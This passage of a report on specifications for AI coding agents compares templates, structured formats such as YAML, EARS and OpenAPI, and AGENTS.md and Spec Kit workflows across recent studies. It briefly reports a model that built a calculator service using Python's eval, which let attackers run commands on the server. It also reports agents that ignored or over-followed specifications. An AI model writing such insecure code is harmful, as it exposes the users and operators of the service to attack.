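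A simpler explanation is that the templates differ. The short template has a field for acceptance criteria, while the long one, as printed, doesn't, though the accompanying text can be read as including it. Acceptance criteria may therefore just indicate that someone used the short template. Functional requirements show the reverse pattern, because only the long template lists them by name, and 2.80 matches the overall odds ratio between the two template groups. The result is not a good reason to leave out acceptance criteria.

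Finally, the participants used a 2024 chatbot rather than a coding agent. On average, their prompts included only 60% of the items from a long specification and 45% from a short one. An agent that reads the whole specification file might benefit more, but a newer model might also infer more of the missing rules, which would reduce the benefit. Filling in the long template also made people think harder about the problem, which could have improved their programs regardless of what ChatGPT read.

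### What well-specified projects write

In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied 114 open-source projects whose specifications guide coding agents. They scored each project from 0 to 3 on ten qualities. Seven came from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, an international standard for software requirements, and three covered matters such as dependencies and the plans and task lists that accompany a specification. For each quality, the researchers took the top-scoring fifth of projects, including ties, and labelled what individual passages did. They then grouped the labels from 5,675 passages into 40 practices.

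Thirty blogs, guides and similar sources contained no further practices, and most of the 15 practitioners interviewed endorsed every one. Many of the practices make a requirement easier to check. One project required query results "within 5 seconds for networks up to 500 devices", which gives both the limit and the conditions under which it applies. Other practices include marking decisions that are still open and using "must" consistently. One practitioner's team avoids "should" because an agent may treat it as optional.

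Bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits in the third of projects with the best specifications and 20.4% in the third with the worst. Good specifications may not be the cause, because Claudino and colleagues didn't control for team size or other differences between projects. The median number of contributors was 12.5 in the top third and three in the bottom third. A larger team might write better specifications and also catch more bugs in review, or it might need better specifications because more people have to coordinate.

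The measure also counts only commits whose messages begin with a word such as "fix", so it partly depends on how teams word their messages. An automated scan of the code found similar median bug rates in both groups, 0.235 and 0.248 per thousand lines, though there was a weak association across all the projects. The 40 practices come from the projects with the highest-scoring documents rather than those with the best software. They make a sensible checklist for reviewing a specification, but nobody has yet tested whether each one helps an agent.

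### When to stop

More detail can even do harm. For *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) edited programming exercises by making words vaguer, deleting one requirement or adding typos. On HumanEval's short exercises, the edits turned about 40 failing programs into passing ones for every 100 that they broke. On longer competition problems, which include explanations, limits and worked examples, the edits fixed 99 for every 100 that they broke.

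The longer problems often repeat information in several places, so an example may make up for a missing sentence. Extra details can also mislead. One problem was to find the shortest trip through a set of cities, and its text said that no road was longer than 10⁹. Given that limit, a model subtracted the length of the longest road instead of the longest route. It got the answer right when the limit was removed. Akli and colleagues think the limit and a warning about large numbers together led the model to use the wrong method.

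These results support pairing an important rule with an example, such as keep-last with [1,2,3,2,4] and its result, and being more selective about incidental details, but they don't justify leaving out rules that nothing else in the request conveys. Some decisions can wait. One practitioner in the EPIC interviews questioned detailed delivery planning at the start of a project, when "you just want to be able to run it right now". A time limit for processing a million numbers can wait until someone has a list that long, but a ban on altering the only copy of the customer list has to be in place before the agent starts.

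## Templates, YAML and other structured formats

A writer who knows which decisions to state can put them in paragraphs or in a structured format, which has fixed fields or a fixed syntax. Onagh and Nayebi's long template cut failures by almost half, but it also changed what people wrote down, so their experiment can't show whether an agent does better with the same decisions in YAML than in a paragraph. Experiments that vary only the form mostly find small differences. The larger differences appear with weaker models and with formats that are close to code. A program can also check a structured format for some mistakes before the agent starts.

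### The duplicates request in five formats

Suppose the person wants drop-repeats, which turns [1,2,3,2,4] into [1,3,4]. YAML and JSON are notations for storing data in named fields. YAML shows the structure by indentation, and JSON uses braces and quotation marks. A YAML record of the request could look like this:

```yaml
task: remove_duplicates
repeated_numbers: drop_all
order: as_in_input
example:
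  input: [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]
  output: [1, 3, 4]
change_original_list: false
```

EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, keeps ordinary sentences but limits how they are built. According to *PAGE* (2025), its creators studied real specifications and found that a few sentence patterns covered most practical cases, so people can use EARS without learning a formal language. It has five patterns:

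| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Always true | The function shall leave the original list unchanged. |
| Event | When the caller passes a list, the function shall return the numbers that occur exactly once in it. |
| State | While another program is editing the list, the function shall wait. |
| Optional feature | Where the program includes a sorting option, the function shall offer ascending order. |
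| Unwanted situation | If the list contains text, then the function shall return an error. |

The patterns require the writer to name a response and the condition that triggers it, but they don't restrict the rest of the wording. "When the caller passes a list, the function shall remove duplicates" is correct EARS but can still be read in four ways.

A Given-When-Then scenario describes one example as a starting situation, an action and a result:

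```
Scenario: A number occurs twice
  Given the list [4, 2, 3, 2, 1]
  When the program removes duplicates
  Then the result is [4, 3, 1]
```

Only drop-repeats gives this result, so the scenario rules out the other three readings. A tool can also run the scenario as a test if some extra code connects each line to the program.

OpenAPI is a format for describing a web service: the addresses that accept requests, the data that each request must contain, and the possible responses. This fragment describes a service that removes duplicates:

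```yaml
paths:
  /remove-duplicates:
    post:
      requestBody:
        content:
          application/json:
            schema:
              type: array
              items: { type: integer }
      responses:
        '200':
          description: The list without duplicates
          content:
            application/json:
              schema:
                type: array
                items: { type: integer }
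                uniqueItems: true
```

A typed interface is a piece of program code that gives the names of functions and the types of their inputs and outputs, but not how they work. In TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, it could be:

```typescript
interface ListTools {
  removeDuplicates(numbers: readonly number[]): number[];
}
```

With `readonly`, the compiler rejects code that would alter the original list. All four readings fit the interface, since each takes a list of numbers and returns another.

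### What a schema can check

A schema is a set of rules about which fields a file must have and which values they can take. This one covers part of the YAML record:

```yaml
required: [repeated_numbers, order, change_original_list]
properties:
  repeated_numbers:
    enum: [keep_first, keep_last, drop_all]
  change_original_list:
    type: boolean
```

A validator, which is a program that compares a file with a schema, would catch some mistakes in the record and miss others:

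| Mistake | Caught? |
|---|---|
| The writer leaves out `repeated_numbers` | Yes |
| The writer enters `repeated_numbers: true` | Yes, because `true` is not one of the three options |
| The writer enters `change_original_list: sometimes` | Yes, because the value must be true or false |
| The writer enters `keep_first` but wants drop-repeats | No |
| The example gives [1,2,3,4], which contradicts `drop_all` | No |
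| The lists will contain text as well as numbers, and the schema has no field for that | No |

The list of options may help more than the check itself, because it shows the writer that there is a choice to make. But the schema's author has to know the options in advance, so schemas suit recurring decisions, such as what to do with duplicate records, better than the unusual rules of a single project.

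A required field can also be left blank. In *PromptResponse*, Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026) converted the HumanEval exercises to a single nine-field template. Only 3.7% of the exercises came with a separate list of constraints, so the constraints field was nearly always blank. In a real project, a blank could mean that there are no constraints or that nobody considered them. A schema can forbid blanks and make the writer enter "none", though people can also enter that without considering constraints.

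The OpenAPI fragment shows a further limit, because it describes the request and the response separately and has no rule for how the response must depend on the request. Its last line forbids repeated numbers in the response, so a validator would reject [1,1,3,4], which Lahiri's contract for drop-repeats allowed. But the validator would accept the results of all four readings.

Even a program that follows its schema exactly can be dangerous. One task in *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) is to build an online calculator from an OpenAPI file. The request contains a text field called `expression`, such as "1 + 2*3", and the response contains a text field called `result`. Qwen2.5 72B, an open-weight model, passed the expression to Python's `eval`, which runs any code it receives. The calculator returned results of the right type, but an attacker could use it to run commands on the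 server. With added security instructions, the same model wrote a safe version.

Agents seem to make few mistakes about what a schema covers. In *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026), agents built a blogging service from an OpenAPI file with 19 operations. The researchers sorted two models' failed runs by cause. For each model, only 3.6% of failures were schema or format errors. About 71% were logic errors, where the server started and offered the right addresses but behaved incorrectly.

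### The same content in a different form

Thureck and colleagues reformatted the 164 HumanEval exercises as JSON, Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and tables) or YAML without changing the wording. They also had a small model, Mistral 7B, rewrite the descriptions to make them clearer. GPT-4o then attempted every version of every exercise ten times.

| Version of the exercises | Attempts that passed all tests |
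|---|---|
| Original | 88.6% |
| JSON | 90.1% |
| Markdown | 89.0% |
| YAML | 87.3% |
| Rewritten by Mistral 7B | 74.8% |

The first four versions were within three points of one another. The rewritten descriptions did much worse, and GPT-4o failed all ten attempts on 18.3% of them, compared with 3.7% of the originals. Moving text into fields with a script appears to do little harm, but a model can damage the text when it paraphrases it. Mistral 7B is weak by current standards, but comparing a converted specification with the original is still a good idea.

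In *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?*, Pereira and Garcia (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on the same exercises. They added a requirement about performance, error handling, readability or "code smells" (patterns that make code hard to maintain). They wrote each requirement in three forms: a single line, a detailed paragraph based on the software quality standard ISO/IEC 25010, and a JSON record with the same content as the paragraph. They also worded each form ten different ways so that the result wouldn't depend on one particular wording.

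The paragraph and the JSON record gave almost the same results. On the ordinary tests, their pass rates differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. On a more extensive set of tests, the largest gap was for error handling, where the pass rate was 76.0% with the paragraph and 78.4% with JSON. This gap was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.080). Content mattered more than format, as both detailed forms led to fewer style warnings per line of code than the single line did for all four requirements.

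This is good evidence that JSON has no special effect on a strong model, but the test was easy. GPT-5.4 passed more than 92% of the ordinary tests in every condition, which left little room for improvement. The exercise also kept its original form, and only the added requirement changed.

A third comparison measured how well a model reads descriptions of an existing project. *Formal Architecture Descriptors as Navigation Primitives for AI Coding Agents* (Jin, 2026) described a project's modules and rules in four formats: JSON, YAML, Markdown and S-expressions, which are nested lists in parentheses. The model answered 19 of 20 questions correctly with each format. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the right place in the code for 24 tasks. It succeeded on 13 without a description, 14 with JSON, 14 with S-expressions and 15 with Markdown. It averaged 2.9 to 3.4 steps with a description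 and 5.2 without one.

Jin was proposing S-expressions as a new format for such descriptions, so he had no incentive to find that the model read all the formats equally well. He notes that the samples were too small to detect anything but a large difference.

### Whole programs

Larger differences appear when a model has to build a complete program. Vero and colleagues combined 28 web services with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks, and described each service both in OpenAPI and in plain text. With OpenAPI instead of plain text, the share of programs that passed every functional test rose by 9.6 points for GPT-4o, 7.9 for o3-mini and 5.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share that also withstood the researchers' attacks rose by only 1.9 to 3.9 points, as expected, since OpenAPI describes data rather than security risks.

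Thureck and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, and JSON raised its score by only 1.5 points. The difference between the tasks may explain this. A short exercise has one function, whose first line already gives its name and inputs. The tests for a web service send requests to exact addresses and check for exact field names and status codes, so a program with correct logic can fail because of one wrong name. OpenAPI has a fixed place for each of these details.

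But the two descriptions may not have carried exactly the same information. The OpenAPI versions averaged 419 tokens and the plain-text versions 280. For a service that manages mailing-list subscriptions, the figures were 569 and 165. OpenAPI's repeated keywords account for some of the extra length, but a writer who turns a long file into a short paragraph can easily lose a detail. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025 and had to write each program in one attempt, without running it.

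Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, used agents that could compile and run their code. The task was to build a task-management service with seven components, 25 routes (combinations of an address and an action) and rules such as "services must not call each other directly". He wrote the specification in five formats:

- **Prose**, in ordinary paragraphs.
- **Mermaid**, a text notation for diagrams, with numbered constraints and reasons for the main decisions.
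- **OpenAPI**, added to the diagrams and constraints.
- **C4**, which describes a system as containers and the components inside them.
- **TypeScript interfaces**, with rules about which files may use which others.

Six models each attempted every format three times, for 90 trials in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the results from 1 to 10 without being shown which format the agent had received. The last column is the difference between a model's scores for its best and worst formats.

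| Model | Prose | Mermaid | OpenAPI | C4 | TypeScript | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.42 | 8.50 | 8.42 | 8.33 | 8.42 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 7.33 | 7.17 | 6.58 | 6.83 | 7.50 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.08 | 6.92 | 6.83 | 6.75 | 6.83 | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.58 | 6.42 | 7.25 | 6.42 | 7.08 | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.75 | 6.00 | 6.50 | 6.83 | 6.67 | 1.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.83 | 6.42 | 6.92 | 6.67 | 4.50 | 2.42 |

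Canedo concludes that structured formats are a "capability equalizer" that helps weaker models most and hardly affects the strongest. The table supports this only in part. Prose was the worst format for three of the four weaker models, and the format made no visible difference for Sonnet. But the spread between formats was slightly larger for GPT-5 than for GPT-5-mini, and GPT-5 did better with prose than with OpenAPI. The largest spread, 2.42 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, was due to a low score with TypeScript, a structured format, and would be 1.09 without it.

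Each cell also has only three trials. Sonnet's three Mermaid trials scored 9.50, 8.75 and 7.25, so its scores varied much more by chance than by format. Haiku's result is more convincing because its worst OpenAPI trial (6.50) beat its best prose trial (6.25). If the format had no effect, that would still happen one time in 20, and the table allows many such comparisons.

The choice of judge adds further uncertainty. When GPT-5 rescored 30 of the trials, its overall scores correlated with Sonnet's at only 0.47. Automated checks also sometimes contradicted the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro's TypeScript trials have the lowest score in the table, yet the checks found all 25 routes and full compliance with the parts of the architecture they could test.

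Canedo puts most weight on the route counts. Gemini 2.5 Flash covered 33% of the routes with prose, Mermaid or OpenAPI, 67% with C4 and 100% with TypeScript. He argues that this needs no statistical test because a program counted the routes exactly, but the agent's behaviour still varies from trial to trial. Three trials would produce these averages if each covered either all the routes or none. In that case, the improvement from 33% to 100% would mean that three trials succeeded instead of one.

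A route also counted as covered if the code contained a handler for it, whether or not the handler worked. Gemini 2.5 Flash never ran its finished program, and only 10% of its attempts to compile the code succeeded. The interfaces may well have served as a checklist for a weak model, but full coverage doesn't show that the service worked.

For a strong model, token use may matter more than the small differences in quality. Sonnet used an average of 433,000 tokens per trial with prose, 458,000 with OpenAPI, 615,000 with TypeScript and 1,060,000 with Mermaid. In some Mermaid trials, Sonnet kept rewriting code that already compiled, trying to match the specification more closely.

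Leaving out the architecture had a much larger effect than changing its format. In three extra trials, Sonnet received the features and routes but nothing about components or how they should communicate, and its average score fell from 8.42 to 5.08. Much of this drop was inevitable, since two of the four scores measured compliance with an architecture that the agent hadn't seen. Sonnet still implemented every route.

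### When a model writes the specification

People increasingly have an agent write the specification as well as the code. The format can then change the content, because headings and fields suggest what to look for. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecFirst*, gave one agent a finished program that it could run but not read, along with the program's documentation. It experimented with the program and wrote a specification, and a second agent used this to build a copy. On 50 tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, the format of the specification had a modest effect:

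| Specification | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| None | 55.9% |
| Free form | 60.7% |
| Requirements with "must" or "should", and Given-When-Then scenarios | 61.7% |
| Six headings | 62.6% |

The headings were an overview, flags (command-line options), input, output format, error patterns and edge cases. Any specification added at least 4.8 points, though the extra agent raised the cost by about half for this model across the full set of tasks. A simple set of headings did at least as well as a more formal layout. The best and worst formats differed by only 1.9 points, and Chen and colleagues report no significance test for that difference.

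Headings didn't guarantee precise answers either. The researchers examined 50 failed tests from their main experiment, which used the six headings. In 26% of them, the specification mentioned the feature but left out a detail, such as which exit code accompanies an error. In another 10% the specification omitted the feature, and in 4% it described the feature incorrectly. A separate field for the exit code might have prevented some of these failures. But in 52% the specification was correct and complete, and the second agent still didn't follow it.

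Models can also make mistakes in the notation itself. In Jin's experiment, a model wrote 24 descriptions in each format. A program could read all the JSON files, 23 of the S-expressions and 22 of the YAML files. When he then deliberately introduced errors, 50% of those in YAML changed the meaning without causing an error message, compared with 21% in JSON. In the YAML record above, two extra spaces before `change_original_list` would turn the rule into part of the example, and the file would still load. A validator would catch this particular mistake, because the schema requires the field at the top level.

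Jin criticizes JSON because one missing brace makes the whole file unreadable. For a specification, this is arguably the safer failure, because the user finds out before the agent has built anything. Both kinds of failure matter most when a program loads the file. An agent reading the file as text can probably work out where a missing brace belongs, but it might also overlook a misplaced rule.

A model is more likely to make errors in an unfamiliar notation. *Shorter Is Not Cheaper* (2026) had three Claude models create animated explanations, either as ordinary web pages or in a compact specification language designed for animations. All 180 web pages were valid on the first attempt, but only 85% to 95% of the specifications were, depending on the model. One round of repairs raised the share of valid specifications to between 97% and 100%. These were finished products rather than instructions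 to an agent, but a team that invents its own specification language may have the same problem.

Agents may also differ in which specifications they can use well. *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (2026) moved specifications between tools. Amazon's development tool Kiro wrote a specification of about 1,597 lines, while Google's Gemini wrote one of about 193. The longer one didn't consistently lead to better software. Having Gemini rewrite Kiro's specification in its own format changed Gemini's results substantially, but the same approach brought no consistent improvement for GitHub's Copilot. A team that switches agents should therefore retest its old specifications.

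### The cost of more constraints

Structured formats make it easy to add requirements, and each requirement gives the agent something else to get right. Dente and colleagues measured this by keeping the OpenAPI file for the blogging service the same and adding up to three technical constraints: a four-layer code structure, a particular database, and a particular library for accessing it. With eight web frameworks, this made 80 tasks. The tests sent 32 requests to each finished service and checked 291 details of the responses.

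For the eight combinations of model and agent software that coped well with the basic task, the share of checks passed fell by an average of 30 points between no added constraints and all three. Individual losses ranged from 13.6 to 45.5 points. The researchers also compared pairs of tasks that differed in a single constraint:

| Added constraint | Average change in checks passed |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL database | −19.3 points |
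| SQLite database | −14.3 points |
| Four layers of code | −9.1 points |
| SQLAlchemy library for database access | −1.5 points |
| Sequelize library for database access | −0.6 points |

Any run that broke a constraint scored zero, but this penalty explains little of the decline. Without it, scores still fell by an average of 28 points, so the services themselves worked less well.

This result isn't a reason to leave such constraints out of a request. A service that stores its data in PostgreSQL is harder to build than one that can keep everything in memory, however the request describes it. If someone needs the database but doesn't ask for it, the agent may write a program that passes more tests but loses its data when it restarts. Once the agent had to use a database, the two library constraints barely lowered the results, and for GPT-5.2 the library requirement even improved them. The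 researchers think this requirement made clear how the program should access its data.

The choice of framework also mattered. With the same OpenAPI file, three models passed an average of 51.4% of the checks in Express and 24.2% in FastAPI. If the user has no preference, it is better to leave the template's framework field blank.

Pereira and Garcia's results for error handling illustrate a similar risk. The pass rate on the more extensive tests fell from 81.0% with the single line to 76.0% with a detailed requirement written as a paragraph and 78.4% with one written as JSON, probably because the code checked its inputs and raised errors where the tests expected an ordinary result. Such caution may be right for a payment system but unnecessary in a short script. A template with a mandatory field for error handling would encourage people to ask for it in both cases.

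### When the form matters

A strong model seems to extract the same decisions from clear prose as from a structured file, so its users can choose whichever format they find easiest to write and check, as long as the content is complete. The evidence suggests that cheaper models do better with structure, though no single format was best for all of them. Anyone planning to run a cheap model many times can try the same task in two formats, with more than three attempts in each.

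Formats close to code are most useful where the program has to work with other software. If a mobile app expects a field called `assigneeId`, an OpenAPI file or a typed interface gives the agent the exact name to copy, while a paragraph about "the person responsible" leaves the agent to choose a name. A rule such as "a current address matters more than an old one" benefits much less from these formats, because neither has a type for it and the rule would end up as a sentence in a description field.

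The strongest reason to use a structured format is that a tool can enforce it. The TypeScript compiler can reject code that doesn't match an interface every time the agent compiles, and a validator can compare a running service's responses with its OpenAPI file. Canedo cites a system called CodeSpec, in which programs checked the architecture and gave the agent feedback while it worked. Its pass rate on complex tasks was 71.8%, compared with 43.8% for textual specifications. The two conditions differed in more than format, since the CodeSpec agent also learned about its mistakes in time to correct them. A YAML file that no program loads provides no such feedback, so it mainly helps the person who has to fill in the fields.

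## Specification files kept with the code

A request typed into a chat is useful for one session. As Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, teammates can't review it afterwards and later agents can't read it. A file in the repository stays next to the code, and version control keeps its earlier versions.

Suppose the shop owner tells an agent in a chat to keep a customer's current address when the mailing list contains two, and the agent writes code that keeps the last one listed. Six months later, another agent rewrites the function to make it faster. It has no access to the chat, so it may keep the first address instead. A rule written in a specification file can prevent this if the second agent reads it and the file is still up to date.

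### Standing instructions and feature specifications

A standing instruction file applies to every task in a project. The usual names are `AGENTS.md`, which many agents support, and `CLAUDE.md`, which Claude Code uses. The software around the model adds the file to the prompt. More than 60,000 open-source projects have such a file, according to a count that Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) cite in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. Typical contents are an overview of the code, commands for running the tests and rules of style. A short file could read:

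```
Use uv to install packages and run the tests.
Keep lists in their original order unless the task asks for sorting.
Never edit the files in customers/backup.
```

A feature specification covers one part of the program, such as how the mailing list handles duplicates. Böckeler notes that such a specification is relevant only to tasks that create or change that part. The rule about current addresses therefore belongs in the mailing list's specification, and the ban on editing the backup belongs in the standing file.

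### From request to code with Spec Kit

GitHub's Spec Kit is an open-source set of commands and templates that works with many coding agents. Microsoft (2025) describes the folder it adds to a project, which holds templates for the specification, the plan and the task list. Spec Kit also has its own standing instruction file, `constitution.md`, for principles that apply to every change. The rest of the workflow, as GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) explains it, has these steps:

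| Step | What the person does | What the agent produces |
|---|---|---|
| `/specify` | Describes what the feature should do and why | `spec.md`, the full specification |
| `/plan` | Gives the technical direction, such as the database to use | `plan.md`, the technical design |
| `/tasks` | Runs the command | `tasks.md`, a list of small jobs |
| Implementation | Starts the work and checks the result | The code |

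For the mailing list, the owner might type, "Remove duplicate customers so that nobody gets the newsletter twice." The agent expands this sentence into a specification of a page or more, which must include a rule for which address to keep. If the owner hasn't given one, the agent may ask or write down a guess. The best time for the owner to correct a guess is before running `/plan`, because the agent bases the plan, the tasks and the code on the specification.

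In Spec Kit, the user runs each command and implicitly approves the last file by moving on to the next command, with no separate approval step. The files also contain checklists, such as lists of points the user still has to clarify, but Böckeler warns that a model interprets these, so there is no guarantee that the agent will follow them.

Amazon's Kiro has a similar workflow with three files. According to Kiro's documentation, `requirements.md` holds user stories and acceptance criteria in EARS, `design.md` holds the architecture, and `tasks.md` holds the steps. Kiro stops for approval between phases unless the user selects the "Quick Spec" option. To change a requirement later, the user edits `requirements.md` and clicks "Refine", and Kiro updates the other two files.

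### What happens to the specification afterwards

Böckeler distinguishes three approaches, which differ in what people do once the code works:

| Approach | After the code works | When a rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| Spec-first | The team may delete the specification or leave it as it is | Someone writes a new specification for the change |
| Spec-anchored | The team keeps the specification | Someone updates both the specification and the code |
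| Spec-as-source | The team keeps the specification and never edits the code | Someone edits the specification and a tool regenerates the code |

When she tried the tools in September 2025, she found that Kiro and Spec Kit were in practice spec-first. Tessl, a third tool, was experimenting with spec-as-source. Each of its specifications corresponded to one code file, which had a comment at the top telling people not to edit it.

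In *Spec-Driven Development*, Piskala (2026) advocates spec-as-source and argues that the code and the specification cannot diverge under it, because the code always comes from the specification. This is reasonable for a conventional code generator, such as those car makers use to turn Simulink diagrams into C, but a language model may settle decisions the specification leaves open differently each time. Böckeler repeatedly generated code from the same Tessl specification and got varying results. She reduced the variation by making the specification progressively more precise. If the only instruction in a specification is "remove duplicates", regenerating the code after an unrelated edit could switch it from keeping the last duplicate to keeping the first.

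Piskala recommends the spec-anchored approach for most software in regular use, with tests that fail when the code departs from the specification. This approach takes discipline, since every change in behaviour requires editing both the specification and the code.

### The ETH Zurich evaluation

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether standing instruction files help agents complete tasks. They built 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such a file. Each agent attempted every task once without a file, once with a file it had generated using the command its maker recommends, and once with the project developers' file. Hidden tests determined whether the agent had succeeded.

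| Agent and model | No file | Agent's file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3 30B | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither kind of file changed the success rate significantly compared with no file (p = 0.37 for agent-written files and 0.21 for developer-written ones). Developer-written files did significantly better than agent-written ones (p = 0.038). The researchers also ran the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, which come from popular projects without instruction files. Agent-written files lowered the average success rate on those tasks by about half a percentage point, a difference also well within chance.

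Agent-written files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%.

### Obedience without more success

The files changed what the agents did. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, but they didn't solve more tasks.

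Many instructions concern how the agent works, such as a team's rule to install packages with uv. Following that rule doesn't make a bug fix more likely to be right. The benchmark's hidden tests check only what the program does, so they don't measure whether the agent followed the rule, even though the team may care about it.

Much of the information was also in the projects' other documentation. When the researchers deleted all of that documentation, agent-written files raised success by 2.7% on average in the three agent-model pairs they retested. With the documentation in place, overviews of the code didn't help agents find the relevant files any sooner.

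Extra instructions can also add work without improving the result. Removing the section on testing from the agent-written files cut GPT-5.2's costs by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, and did not significantly change its success rate.

Finally, the new tasks left little for a file to add, because the researchers had an agent rewrite each task description to include the expected behaviour and, for new features, a precise specification. A rule such as "keep lists in their original order" would probably help more with a vague request. The study therefore gives good reason to leave general overviews out of these files, but it doesn't show that a project's unusual rules are useless. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including requirements that the agent can't find elsewhere.

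### A second test with two agents

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with newer models and three attempts per task. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, all from three Python projects. The agents received either no file, the full `AGENTS.md` in the prompt, or reference pages to consult when needed.

| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
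|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full `AGENTS.md` | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Reference pages | 55.6% | 52.9% |

An ordinary significance test can miss a difference because the experiment is small, so Khatri also used equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. These tests ruled out any difference of 10 percentage points or more for Claude Code and 15 or more for Codex.

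Khatri calls these limits descriptive, and they may be too narrow. Most tasks had the same result on every attempt, whatever the agent received, so they added almost no variation to the calculation. In Khatri's simulation, an experiment of this size detected a true effect of 30 points only 57% of the time. He estimates that detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks.

Khatri's examination of the failures is more helpful. In four tasks where the agent nearly succeeded, it lacked skill rather than information about the project. One task required the program to renew a login token in advance, but the agent's version only tried again after a request had failed. He repeated two of these tasks with both agents, and adding `AGENTS.md` never turned a consistent failure into a pass.

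A file can still save time. One project's `AGENTS.md` contained a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt and took about 45 minutes. With it, the averages were 2.44 runs and 34 minutes. The difference could be chance, since it comes from only five tasks, but it is plausible that the warning led Claude Code to run the full suite less often.

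### What feature specifications contain

Neither experiment tested feature specifications. Agarwal and colleagues studied how people use them. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development, and analysed Reddit discussions and 266 active open-source projects. They also used a language model to classify 1,000 specifications from these projects.

An estimated 82% of the specifications described new features. People usually didn't write specifications for small changes and urgent fixes. Nearly all the specifications stated what the software should do. Although the guidance for OpenSpec and Spec Kit, the two tools used for most of the sample, is to leave out details of how to build it, 77.6% included them. Interviewees added these details when they doubted the agent's ability or when it lacked knowledge of, for example, a company's internal systems.

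Implementation details may help the agent at first, but they go out of date easily. Three-quarters of the specifications with such details named particular classes, functions, files, data structures or library versions. If someone renames a function, a specification that names it becomes wrong even though the program still does what people want.

### When code and specification disagree

Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways that code and its specification can come to disagree. In implementation drift, the agent departs from the specification while writing the code, for example by keeping the first address when the specification requires the current one. In spec decay, someone changes the code later without updating the specification. For example, the owner might have an agent change the program to allow customers two addresses, while the file still requires one.

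Drift calls for correcting the code, while decay calls for correcting the specification. An automated check can show that the two disagree, but a person has to decide which is wrong. If nobody does, a later agent could follow the outdated specification and undo a change that the owner wanted.

Of the specification files in the 266 projects, 81.5% had only one recorded commit, but Agarwal and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that people rarely update them. Most of the files come from OpenSpec, which writes a separate file for each change and moves it to an archive when the work is done. The recorded history doesn't follow a file there, and there is little reason to edit an archived change anyway.

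OpenSpec's main specifications are a better guide to whether teams revise their specifications, because each describes the current behaviour of one part of the system and teams should keep it up to date. Of these, 47% had one recorded commit and 30% had three or more, so many teams evidently revise them. Those with one commit may be out of date, or the behaviour they describe may never have changed, and commit counts don't show which.

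### When agents write the specifications

Nearly all the interviewees told agents what they wanted, had them draft the specifications, and reviewed the results. Some found that the draft helped them notice what they hadn't decided. It can only help in this way if they read it, but ten of the 13 interviewees who hadn't built a tool read specifications partially or left most of the review to other agents.

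In a more extreme case, reported in *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026), 18 pairs of students in a university course had one week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with coding agents. They had to write a specification for each part before its code. Agents committed 69% of the 277 specifications, and students explicitly marked only 1% as handwritten. The origin of the other 30% is unknown.

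The researchers found 27 prompts that asked an agent for a specification. Half were at least 120 words long, but one consisted only of "you can write the spec". That prompt contains nothing about what the students wanted, though the agent may have learned more from the rest of the conversation. The resulting specification can still look thorough. Of the specifications that agents committed, 91% had acceptance criteria, compared with 73% of those of unknown origin. Only a third of the 33 students surveyed agreed that the specification was truly theirs.

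Students edited only 12% of the specifications after implementation began, although a one-week project gives little occasion for updates. One team also faked the order of its files. It asked an agent for specifications that appeared to date from the start of the project, then replaced the project's history. Three of the new files carried dates from before the repository existed. Pinto and colleagues discovered the backdating through GitHub's separate activity log, since the team had rewritten the dates in the repository itself.

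The deadline and the size target encouraged shortcuts, so these rates probably don't apply to professional teams. But the case shows that a repository full of specifications is weak evidence that anyone thought about the requirements first.

### Too much to read, and no guarantee

Böckeler's main complaint is the amount of text. When she asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit created many repetitive files for a medium-sized feature, and she concluded she would rather review code than all those files. In the projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the median Spec Kit specification had 1,286 words, not counting the plan and the task list.

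She also complains that the agent often didn't follow all this text. During planning, Spec Kit's agent wrote notes on classes that already existed. It later mistook the notes for new requirements and created the classes again. At other times it went too far in following an instruction. She worries that the files give people a false sense of control.

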